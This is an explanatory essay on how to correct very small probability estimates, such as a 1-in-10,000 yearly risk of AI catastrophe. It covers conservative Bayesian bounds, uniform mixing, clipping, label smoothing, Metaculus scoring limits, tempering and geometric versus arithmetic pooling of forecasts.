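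The limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, and the calculation does not show that the collider was dangerous. Physicists found flaws in two safety arguments, but the conclusions of both survived, which is some evidence that the collider was safe. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction left the strangelet risk negligible. Giddings and Mangano found a problem in the simple cosmic-ray argument, since black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth while those from a collider might not. They then reached the same conclusion using white dwarfs.

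### If the argument fails

The same choice determines how the working estimate changes. The table's totals are based on an assumed 99% chance that the reasoning behind the 1 in 10,000 estimate is sound, so the sound case contributes 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 to each total.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument fails | Contribution of the failed case | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000109 |
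| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000199 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | about 0.0051 |
| 1 | 0.01 | about 0.0101 |

With the same chance that the argument is wrong, the total can be 9% above the original estimate or about 100 times as high. Raising that chance makes less difference. If it were 10% and the probability in the top row stayed the same, the total would be 0.00019.

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, offers a way to choose a row. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander argues that a reader who discards the model because it has a bug goes back to what they believed without it, which for a two-candidate race is around 50%, so the model's figure is more likely to be too high than too low. P(X|not A) is therefore the probability that someone would give without the argument.

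An argument that someone is 99% sure is correct can lower their probability by at most a factor of 100. Someone who would otherwise have given an AI catastrophe this year a 50% chance can't defend an estimate below 0.5%, so 1 in 10,000 is far too low. If they would otherwise have said 1 in 1,000, which is close to the yearly rate implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the lower limit is 1 in 100,000, and the working estimate of 1 in 10,000 is well above it.

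Doubt about a small estimate should raise it, because a planner needs the average probability, and the higher possibilities affect that average most. A commenter on Alexander's post questioned this because an error on the log-odds scale can be arbitrarily large in either direction. But errors of equal size on that scale don't cancel out in the average. If a forecaster's figure of "1 in 10,000" is equally likely to be 100 times too high or too low, the true probability is either 1 in a million or 1 in 100, and the average is about 1 in 200.

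Another commenter argued that the fallback probability for the collider is minute. The main reason to expect microscopic black holes was string theory, which also predicts that they evaporate. If string theory is wrong, the black holes probably never form. Disaster would require an unknown theory that produces them, keeps them stable and still explains why the stars survive. This is a strong reply to anyone who would put P(X|not A) at 50%. But because it uses physics to judge what would happen if the physics were wrong, it can justify a small fallback probability but not a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰.

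For AI, the size of the correction depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Suppose an analyst reached 1 in 10,000 by assuming that four independent safeguards would all have to fail, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the safeguards share a weakness, so that whatever defeats one defeats them all, the probability is 1 in 10. A flaw elsewhere in the argument might raise the estimate only to 1 in 1,000. If one flaw in ten is a shared weakness, P(X|not A) averages about 0.011, and the total is about 2 in 10,000. In this example the correction doubles the estimate, far less than the bottom half of the table would suggest.

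### Assuming the worst in software safety

Engineers face the same difficulty when they certify software that must almost never fail. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, the software that protects the reactor was originally required to fail at most 1 in 10,000 times that it had to act. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. After a wider review of the plant's safety, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000.

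Bishop and colleagues asked what an expert in this position can safely claim. Suppose the expert will say only that the failure probability is below y, with confidence 1−x. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. The worst of them places all the confidence exactly at y and all the doubt at certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

(1−x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If y is 1 in 10,000 and the doubt is 1%, this bound is 0.0101, as in the last row of the table. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor considers every prior distribution that fits the stated beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer.

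The bound requires very high confidence before any testing. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculated that an expert who wants to claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 must be 99.91% sure that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues themselves judged the bound too conservative to be useful when it is based on prior beliefs alone.

Successful tests lower the bound quickly. For the working estimate with 1% doubt, the method gives a bound of 0.0026 after one success and 0.00017 after 50. A single success helps so much because it rules out the possibility that the software always fails. The bound never falls below y, however many tests succeed, unless the expert also gives some probability to the software being perfect.

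Testing helps much less with estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Each year counts as one test, so 50 tests would take 50 years. The method also requires that tests represent future use, and AI systems change so much from year to year that a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the next year's systems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites work showing that even small departures from independence between tests can have a significant effect.

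Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) looked for the smallest probability that a system's next m runs would all succeed. If a planner applies the untested bound of 0.0101 separately to each of 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe comes to 40%, but the original beliefs allow at most 1.5%. The 1% doubt counts only once because it is about one argument that covers all 50 years, and 50 years at 1 in 10,000 add about 0.5%.

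Assessors can also argue for a milder assumption than certain failure. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an expert who is sure that an estimate is wrong by no more than a factor of 100. This lowers the bound for the working estimate to about 2 in 10,000, although they note that such a limit on the error is harder to justify. Doubt raises the average even without a worst-case assumption. In their experiment, a group of safety experts was about 90% confident that a system would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. But the group's answers implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100, because the experts also gave some probability to much higher rates.

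The other remedy is to add a second, independent argument. Engineers call a safety case with several independent lines of support "multi-legged", and Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study how much confidence the extra support adds. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Even if catastrophe were certain whenever both failed, the working estimate would rise only to 2 in 10,000. But independence is hard to get. Two rationales from the same AI model may share a mistake, and so may two experts trained in the same field. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument from how it breaks down into smaller claims.

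### Small probabilities that need no correction

Lottery odds are far smaller than the working estimate, yet doubts about the reasoning hardly affect them. Alexander considers Bob, who holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think that it favors Bob than anyone else. P(X|not A) is therefore also one in a billion, and the formula returns the figure it started with. (One commenter pointed out that somebody might have said "million" and been misheard.)

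The working estimate lacks the symmetry of a lottery with a million interchangeable tickets. The ways in which an AI catastrophe could happen or be prevented differ from one another, and a mistake about them can change the probability a great deal.

Alexander's critics worried more about readers who would raise low estimates without asking what the evidence supports. One warned that general advice against very low probabilities encourages people to take hypotheses seriously without evidence. Another, who wrote the essay *Advancing Certainty*, described being pressured into abandoning an estimate of 0.001 in a murder case they had studied in detail. This critic thought that past mistakes made with weaker arguments are no reason to distrust a stronger one.

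Alexander answered that earlier scientists also knew about their predecessors' mistakes and planned to avoid them, but still made new ones. He doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. A third commenter thought it possible if the judge could set aside the contested cases and rule only on the obvious ones. Someone who has forecast many similar events can check how often they were wrong about "obvious" cases, but no such record exists for forecasts of unprecedented AI catastrophes.

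### A floor under every probability

One could skip all these judgments and never let any probability fall below, say, 1 in 10,000. The argument for this floor is that people misjudge their own arguments, especially P(X|not A), and a fixed rule doesn't depend on those judgments. It also protects against flaws that nobody thought to look for.

But the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. The UK lottery used to have about 14 million possible combinations, and giving each a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have made the total about 1,400. In *agb's shortform*, the forum user agb argues that real events often have probabilities below 0.01% or above 99.99%, and that anyone who considers combinations of events has to be extremely confident about some of them. For instance, a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million.

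A universal floor on probabilities also gives weight to every far-fetched threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm. If the threat's probability can't go below a fixed minimum, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make paying look sensible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair for people who accept those probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 or lower should be raised.

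Ord and colleagues considered a similar worry about their own method, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. If a floor raises only the probabilities of threats someone has named, the risks no longer cancel. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's one in a billion was right, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

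A minimum probability is easier to defend for a broad category than for each scenario in it. If an agency gave each of 1,000 mutually exclusive AI catastrophes a minimum probability of 1 in 10,000, the total would be at least 10%, and adding scenarios to the list would raise that minimum further. The agency could avoid this by setting a single allowance for being wrong about AI catastrophes as a whole and dividing it among the scenarios according to their plausibility, so that the total allowance wouldn't depend on the length of the list.

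## Mixing a forecast with a uniform distribution

An agency that wants a single allowance for error can set aside a small share of probability and spread it evenly over the possible outcomes. This is uniform mixing. If a forecaster gives probabilities to K outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, the agency replaces each probability p with

(1−ε)p + ε/K.

The mixing weight ε is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.01. The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the original forecast contributes 1−ε and the uniform distribution over the K outcomes contributes ε. Every outcome gets at least ε/K. This minimum shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, whereas a fixed minimum could push the total above 1 if there were many outcomes.

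For a yes-or-no question, the uniform distribution gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the working estimate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.0051, which is about 51 times the original. Its log-odds move from −9.21 to −5.27. Assuming a 1% chance that the forecaster's argument fails, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, gives the same result. About 98% of the new figure comes from the agency's choice of ε and 2% from the forecaster's estimate.

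### Two guarantees under the log score

Mixing limits how badly a forecast can score. No mixed probability is below ε/K, so the log score can't exceed

−ln(ε/K) = ln(K/ε).

With ε = 0.01 and two outcomes, the log loss is at most ln 200, or 5.30 nats, even if the forecaster called the event impossible and it happens.

Mixing also has a limited cost. Because ε/K is positive, the mixed probability is always greater than (1−ε)p. Taking −ln of both gives

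penalty after mixing < penalty before mixing − ln(1−ε).

At ε = 0.01, mixing therefore adds at most about 0.01 nats to the penalty, however good the original forecast was. With two outcomes, the most it can add is about 0.005 nats (−ln 0.995), which happens when the forecaster gave 100% to the right answer and mixing lowers that to 99.5%.

For the working estimate, mixing reduces the penalty in a year with a catastrophe from 9.21 to 5.28 nats. In a year without one, it raises the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.0051 nats. Whether mixing is worthwhile depends on how often events with such low forecasts happen.

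Mathematicians use the first guarantee to keep losses finite in proofs. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) mixes a predictor half and half with a uniform distribution over whole sequences of n observations. If each observation can take |X| values, the total loss is at most n log|X| + 1. This is the same formula with K = |X|ⁿ and ε = 1/2, measured in bits instead of nats.

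Mixing a whole sequence of forecasts with a uniform distribution adds a smaller penalty than mixing each forecast separately, because the forecaster incurs it only once, but it gives almost no protection against rare events. For 50 yearly yes-or-no forecasts and ε = 0.01, it limits the total penalty to 39 nats. A forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 every year and sees one catastrophe loses only about 9.2 nats without mixing, which is already far below that limit. To get useful protection, the forecaster has to mix every forecast separately and accept the added penalty each time.

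### Clipping and base rates

Clipping is a simpler way to limit the penalty. It raises any probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum, and lowers any probability above 1 minus the minimum to that upper limit. A third method mixes the forecast with a base rate, the frequency of similar events, instead of a uniform distribution. The table applies all three methods to the same forecasts, with ε = 0.01 for both kinds of mixing.

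| Forecast | Uniform mixing | Clipping at 0.5% | Mixing with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5001% | 0.5% | 0.0011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5099% | 0.5% | 0.0109% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.599% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.49% | 1% | 0.991% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 10% | 9.901% |

Uniform mixing preserves the order of the first three forecasts, which clipping makes identical. A reader who knows ε can recover the original forecast by subtracting ε/2 and dividing by 1−ε. In practice, this requires the agency to publish several decimal places, because the first two forecasts become identical again when rounded to 0.5%.

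Researchers who train or test AI forecasters often clip probabilities, because a single forecast of zero could otherwise produce an infinite penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on resolved news questions and clipped its probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the log penalty to about 6.9 nats. They acknowledge that clipping weakens the penalty for overconfidence at very low probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 in a million receives the same penalty as a forecast of 1 in 1,000.

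The minimum varies widely between papers. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, also uses 0.001, but *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses one in a million, which allows a penalty of up to 13.8 nats. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) set the minimum at 1 in 10,000 for individual experts and 1 in 100 million for combined forecasts. Log scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare if any of the forecasts were extreme and wrong.

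Small details of the clipping can also change what a forecaster should report. Turtel and colleagues clip at both ends, so someone who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 gets the same score for any report from 0 to 0.001. That person has no incentive to lie, but also gains nothing by reporting 1 in 10,000 rather than another number in that range.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that applies the minimum of 0.001 only to the probability of the outcome that happened. If the event happens, a report of 0 and an honest report of 1 in 10,000 both count as 0.001. If it doesn't, the report of 0 earns a perfect score and the honest report scores slightly lower. Reporting 0 is therefore never worse and usually better. For any belief δ between 0 and the minimum, it raises the expected score by −(1−δ) ln(1−δ), which is about 0.0001 nats for the working estimate. The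 gain is tiny, but it means the score is no longer proper. The paper's main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no minimum.

Mixing with a base rate b replaces ε/K with εb. The limit on how much mixing can add to the penalty still holds, because it requires only that the added term be positive. The limit on the penalty when the event happens becomes −ln(εb), which is 11.5 nats for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. That is higher than the 9.21 nats the working estimate would lose without mixing. Mixing raises the estimate by only 9% and lowers its penalty in a catastrophic year only to 9.12 nats.

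Mixing in a base rate requires a larger ε to change the forecast much. If the agency gave the forecast and the base rate equal weight, the working estimate would become 0.00055, and the extra penalty in a year without a catastrophe would still be less than 0.0005 nats. The same rule would cut a 90% forecast on an ordinary question to about 45%, so the agency could apply it only to catastrophes for which a rate of 1 in 1,000 is a sensible starting point. Such a rate is hard to find for an event that has never happened.

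### Label smoothing

Machine-learning researchers apply the same formula to training labels, a method called label smoothing. In ordinary training, the label assigns 1 to the right answer and 0 to every other answer. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives the smoothed label as (1−ε)q + ε/K, where q is the original label and K is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question with ε = 0.01, the model trains on 0.995 and 0.005 instead of 1 and 0.

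Suppose a model is trained on many cases in which the event happens 1 time in 10,000. Their smoothed "yes" labels average 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.005, or 0.0051. Because the log score is proper, a perfectly trained model learns to forecast 0.51%, the same number that mixing would produce from a calibrated forecast. Mixing after training also leaves the agency with the original forecast, which a model trained with label smoothing doesn't provide.

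Smoothing the labels is equivalent to adding a penalty for differing from the uniform distribution. The smoothed loss is (1−ε) times the ordinary log loss plus ε times the average of −ln p over all K answers. That average equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the forecast, which measures how much the two differ. Ignoring the constant, dividing by 1−ε leaves the ordinary loss plus ε/(1−ε) times the divergence. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 has a divergence of 3.9 nats, so at ε = 0.01 the added penalty is about 0.04 nats. The penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

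Researchers have mostly applied label smoothing to language models for a different task. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. It finds that overconfidence on exam questions increased after tuning in every language tested, and uses label smoothing as a remedy. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that smoothing can work, but that its benefit can disappear in models with large vocabularies. The size of such a model's internal layers limits how concentrated its predictions can be, so there is less overconfidence to correct. Techniques that sharpen the predictions restore the benefit.

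In these models, the K outcomes are the words or word fragments that could come next, and there may be 100,000 of them. A model writes a forecast such as "0.01%" one digit at a time. Smoothing over the vocabulary makes the model less certain which digit to write, but doesn't particularly push the forecast toward 50%. To protect the forecast itself, a developer would have to smooth the event's outcome, scoring the stated probability against 0.995 or 0.005 instead of 1 or 0.

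### The limits on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast future events, limits both kinds of forecast. For a yes-or-no question, it accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Someone who believes the working estimate of 0.01% can't enter it, because the lowest permitted answer is ten times higher.

For questions about quantities, forecasters give a probability density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density to prevent extreme log scores, according to its *Scores FAQ*. On Metaculus' scale, a flat forecast has a height of 1, so the layer corresponds to ε of about 0.01. Discrete questions with N possible values similarly have a minimum of 0.01/N for each value.

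The two limits don't offer equal protection. Metaculus writes the log score as a reward, so lower is worse. The worst possible log score is ln 0.001, or −6.9, on a yes-or-no question and ln 0.01, or −4.6, on a quantity. Metaculus also reports a rescaled version, the Baseline score, in which an evenly spread forecast scores 0. The worst Baseline scores are −897 for yes-or-no questions and −230 for quantities, but they aren't directly comparable because the rescaling differs between the two types.

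Metaculus forecasters who submit through software give the probability that the answer is at or below each of 201 values. According to the Metaculus interface documentation, each probability must be at least 0.005 percentage points higher than the one before, which is 1% divided by the 200 steps. If the question's range is open at the top, forecasters must also put at least 0.1% above it. On a question about deaths from AI incidents with an open upper bound of one million, every forecaster therefore gives at least a 0.1% chance to more than a million deaths.

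### Whether forecasters should undo the mixing

The FAQ describes the adjusted log score as "also a proper scoring rule". Whether it is proper depends on whether the adjustment comes before or after the forecaster's final report.

Suppose a platform receives a report r, mixes it with the uniform distribution and scores the result. A forecaster who believes the probability is q wants the mixed number to equal q, because the log score is proper. Solving (1−ε)r + ε/2 = q gives the best report:

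r = (q − ε/2)/(1−ε).

With ε = 0.01, someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance should report about 0.5%, and someone who thinks it has a 10% chance should report about 9.6%. For beliefs below 0.5%, the formula gives a negative number, so the best report is 0. A forecaster who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and one who puts it at 1 in a million would both report that the event is impossible.

The incentive to undo the mixing is weak. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% and reports 1% loses an average of about 0.0009 nats compared with one who adjusts the report to undo the mixing. Most people wouldn't bother, though a training algorithm with enough questions might eventually learn to make the adjustment.

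If every forecaster adjusted their reports to undo the mixing, the score would use their actual belief whenever it was between ε/2 and 1−ε/2. Mixing would then have the same effect as clipping to that range. It would still raise the working estimate to 0.5%, but it would not help a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% when it is really 3%. The raw reports would also mislead readers, because a report of 0.5% would stand for a belief of 1%. A platform that mixes after the report should therefore publish the mixed probabilities.

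If the website adds the uniform layer after someone has drawn a curve, that person has a slight reason to draw the curve narrower than they believe. This incentive disappears if the platform limits what forecasters may submit and scores exactly what they submit. The score is then the ordinary log score, and anyone whose belief lies within the limits does best to report it. Under the interface documentation, which describes this arrangement, forecasters add a small uniform component themselves before submitting, so they can see and adjust the final distribution. The FAQ's statement is correct for these forecasters as long as their beliefs satisfy the limits.

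A forecaster whose belief falls outside the permitted limits can't report it honestly. Under the log score, the forecaster does better to raise only the probabilities that are too low, and scale down the rest in proportion, than to mix the belief with a uniform distribution.

### How the division of outcomes changes the result

Uniform mixing gives each listed outcome an equal share of ε, so its effect depends on how the agency divides up the outcomes. If the list has only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe receives half of ε, and the working estimate is 0.0051. If the agency instead lists ten kinds of catastrophe and keeps "no catastrophe" as a single outcome, catastrophe receives 10/11 of ε, and the estimate is 0.0092. If it lists one kind of catastrophe and ten kinds of safe year, catastrophe receives 1/11 of ε, and the estimate is 0.0010. The largest estimate is about nine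 times the smallest, although the forecaster's opinion and ε are the same in all three cases.

The same thing happens with quantities, except that the choice of scale matters instead of the choice of list. Suppose a question about deaths covers a range up to 10 million, and ε is 0.01. On an evenly spaced scale from zero, values above one million fill 90% of the range, so mixing gives them a probability of at least 0.9%. On a scale that starts at one death and gives equal space to each power of ten, they fill one-seventh of the range and get at least 0.14%.

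No single distribution removes the problem. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) discusses two principles for representing complete ignorance. Symmetry requires equal probabilities for all listed outcomes. Embedding requires that an event's probability not depend on how finely someone divides the alternatives. With two outcomes, symmetry gives an event a probability of 1/2. Splitting the other outcome in two lowers this to 1/3, which violates embedding.

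Satisfying both principles requires a set of distributions instead of a single one. If the agency replaced the uniform distribution with the set of all distributions, as in the contamination model of robust statistics, the working estimate would become a range from 0.000099 to 0.0101. But the 2009 paper also points out that someone who starts with the set of all distributions learns nothing from data, because the set stays just as wide after every observation.

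A practical answer is to choose how to divide the outcomes before seeing the forecast, based on the decision to be made. To decide whether to fund protection against any AI catastrophe, the agency can mix the yes-or-no forecast with the uniform distribution first, then split the resulting 0.51% among the ten kinds of catastrophe in the forecaster's proportions. The uniform distribution's probability of one half for a catastrophe is still arbitrary, because having only two outcomes doesn't make them equally plausible.

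### Months and years

Dividing time has a similar effect. A minimum of 0.5% on a yearly forecast allows a yearly probability as low as 0.5%. If the agency applies the same minimum to monthly forecasts, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is at least

1 − 0.995¹² = 5.8%.

With daily forecasts it would be 84%. An agency that asks the same forecaster for monthly and yearly estimates and mixes them all with ε = 0.01 will publish contradictory probabilities.

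The Metaculus limit has the same flaw on a smaller scale. A forecaster can answer as low as 0.1% on one yes-or-no question about the coming year, but twelve questions about its separate months imply at least 1.2% for the year. To keep the yearly and monthly forecasts consistent, the minimum has to shrink with the period it covers. A yearly minimum of 0.5% corresponds to about 0.04% a month, which requires a monthly ε of about 0.0008. Over 50 years, a yearly minimum of 0.5% adds up to at least 22%. A planner overcounts in the same way by applying the worst-case software bound to each year separately.

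### Choosing the mixing weight

For a yes-or-no question, the choice of ε settles the limits on the score and most of what happens to a small estimate.

| ε | Lowest possible probability | Largest penalty (nats) | Limit on extra penalty (nats) | Working estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3.00 | 0.105 | 5.0% (501 times) |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5.30 | 0.010 | 0.51% (51 times) |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.11% (11 times) |
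| 0.0002 | 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.0002 | 0.02% (2 times) |
| 0.00002 | 0.001% | 11.51 | 0.00002 | 0.011% (1.1 times) |

An agency can choose ε by setting the largest penalty it will accept, L, in which case the guarantee gives ε = Ke^(−L). It can also choose ε by limiting the error that smoothing adds. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026), a theoretical paper on making one forecast serve many scoring rules, sets its smoothing weight so that smoothing uses at most one-eighth of the permitted error. Neither method uses information about how likely the catastrophe is.

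Errors in the recorded outcomes provide a more empirical reason for mixing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, suppose that a fraction η of questions resolve the wrong way, equally often in both directions. If the true probability of an event is p, the record will say "yes" with probability

(1−η)p + η(1−p) = η + (1−2η)p.

This is uniform mixing with ε = 2η. Reporting the mixed probability therefore gives the best expected log score against such a record, even for a forecaster who knows p exactly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates (η) of 1–5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool, which would put ε between 0.02 and 0.1.

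In a simple model where true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best clipping level is 2η/(1+2η), where η is the error rate. This gives 2.0% for an error rate of 1% and 9.1% for an error rate of 5%. The expected improvement over honest reporting is 2η − ln(1+2η), or about 0.0002 nats at a 1% error rate and 0.005 nats at 5%.

This ε makes sense for a forecaster competing on a leaderboard with unreliable resolutions, but a planner shouldn't use it. With an error rate of 1%, it turns the working estimate into 1.01%, which is the probability that a database will record a catastrophe, and almost all of that comes from clerical mistakes. The assumption of equal errors in both directions is also implausible, because a resolver is far more likely to misread an ambiguous policy announcement than to record a million deaths that didn't occur.

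The agency could instead choose the ε that would have given the best log score on past forecasts. For rare events, that choice depends on one or two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster has said 1 in 10,000 on 1,000 questions. If no event occurred, the best ε is zero. If one occurred, the best mixed probability is 1 in 1,000, which requires an ε of about 0.0018. A second event would raise the best ε to about 0.0038.

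Because the record provides so little evidence, the agency also has to consider which differences between hazards it wants to keep. With ε = 0.01, the working estimate for a hazard that the forecaster puts at 1 in 1,000 is only 17% higher than for one at 1 in 10,000, although the forecaster thinks the first is ten times as likely. With ε = 0.0002, it is 5.5 times as high, but the working estimate for the rarer hazard is only double the forecast, which is too low if the forecaster underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

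## Tempering a forecast on the log-odds scale

Uniform mixing makes very different small risks look almost alike. An agency that wants to raise low estimates and still see which hazard is rarer can temper them instead. Tempering divides a forecast's log-odds by a number T above 1, called the temperature:

new log-odds = ln(p/(1−p)) / T.

Written as a probability, the tempered forecast is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T)).

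When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the tempered forecast is roughly p^(1/T), or the square root of p when T = 2. The working estimate of 1 in 10,000 has log-odds of −9.21. Halving them gives −4.61, which is a probability of 0.0099, or about 1 in 101.

| Forecast | Tempering, T = 1.5 | Tempering, T = 2 | Uniform mixing, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.5001% |
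| 1 in 10,000 | 0.21% | 0.99% | 0.51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99% | 3.1% | 0.60% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 1.49% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 25% | 10.4% |

Both methods keep the hazards in the same order, but tempering leaves their estimates much further apart. With T = 2, the working estimate is ten times as high as the estimate for a hazard that the forecaster put at 1 in a million, whereas with mixing it is only 2% higher.

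For small probabilities, tempering with T = 2 roughly halves the log-score penalty when the event happens. If the catastrophe in the working estimate happens, the penalty falls from 9.21 nats to 4.62. However, tempering does not set a minimum probability. With T = 2, a forecast of 1 in 100 million becomes 1 in 10,000, and a forecast of 0 stays at 0, so the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

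Tempering also worsens the log score on ordinary questions far more than mixing does. If the correct probability is 10%, tempering with T = 2 changes it to 25% and worsens the expected score by 0.072 nats, while mixing changes it to 10.4% and worsens the score by 0.0001. On any single question, tempering with T = 2 can increase the penalty by as much as 0.19 nats, while mixing can increase it by at most 0.01. A milder temperature doesn't solve this, because raising the working estimate to 0.51%, as mixing does, requires a T of about 1.75, which still turns 10% into 22%.

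It is safer for an agency to temper every forecast about catastrophes and leave its other forecasts unchanged than to temper only forecasts below 1%. With that cutoff, a hazard at 0.9% would rise to 8.7% and overtake one left at 1.1%.

As with mixing, the result depends on how the agency divides the outcomes. Suppose the forecaster splits the working estimate equally among ten kinds of catastrophe. Tempering all eleven outcomes, including no catastrophe, with T = 2 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a total chance of catastrophe of 3.1%, compared with 0.99% when catastrophe is a single outcome. Tempering twelve monthly forecasts separately gives 3.4% for the year.

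### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Tempering takes a weighted average of the log-odds of the forecast and of 50%, with a weight of 1/T on the forecast, whereas mixing takes a weighted arithmetic average of the two probabilities. Since 50% has log-odds of 0, tempering is the same as dividing the forecast's log-odds by T. Averaging log-odds is equivalent to taking a geometric average of the odds. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes a tempered distribution more generally as a geometric average of a hotter and a colder version, rescaled to add up to 1. As the temperature rises, the distribution approaches the uniform one.

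The two averages differ widely when one probability is small. With equal weights, the arithmetic average of 1 in 10,000 and 50% is 25%, while the geometric average of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.99%.

The same choice arises when an agency combines several people's forecasts. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic average is about 1 in 270. The geometric average of the odds gives about 1 in 10,000, which the agency uses as its working estimate. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that one forecaster put the risk at 1 in 100.

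The right average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If the agency believes that one of them is right but has no idea which, the laws of probability give the arithmetic average. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the yearly probability of that loss is above 0.1%, so the agency would buy it using the arithmetic average but not the geometric average.

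Geometric averaging makes more sense if each forecaster holds part of the evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this method logarithmic pooling and explains that it can be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence. The method also limits the influence of one alarmed forecaster. With arithmetic averaging, a single forecast of 50% on a panel of ten keeps the average at 5% or above, whatever the other nine forecast.

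But geometric averaging gives more influence to forecasters who give extremely low probabilities. If the third forecaster above changes 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic average hardly changes, while the geometric average falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 46,000. A single forecast of 0 makes the geometric average 0. An agency worried about overconfidence in the tail should therefore prefer the arithmetic average, or at least publish both.

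*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) pairs arithmetic averaging with the Brier score and geometric averaging with the log score. But if each panel member is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic average has the best expected score under both rules, because both are proper. Using the log score is therefore not enough reason to average geometrically.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, used geometric averages to estimate the chance that various catastrophes would each kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Three members put an alien invasion at 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The group's figure was 0.00014%, about 250 times lower than the arithmetic average of 0.033%. For AI, six forecasts between 1% and 40% had a geometric average of 9.7% and an arithmetic average of 17.3%. The choice of average therefore matters much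 more when forecasts differ by several orders of magnitude.

One forecaster wrote that their estimate for AI varied between 0.2% and 20%, and suggested polling themselves and taking the geometric average. The geometric average of those two figures is about 2%, while the arithmetic average is about 10%. If the forecaster thinks 0.2% and 20% are equally likely to be right, 10% is the one to report.

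### Fitting a temperature to past outcomes

Machine-learning developers usually choose T by a method called temperature scaling. They collect cases with known outcomes and pick the T that gives the best average log score on them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks' probabilities had become less reliable even as their answers became more accurate. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy they tried and often the most effective.

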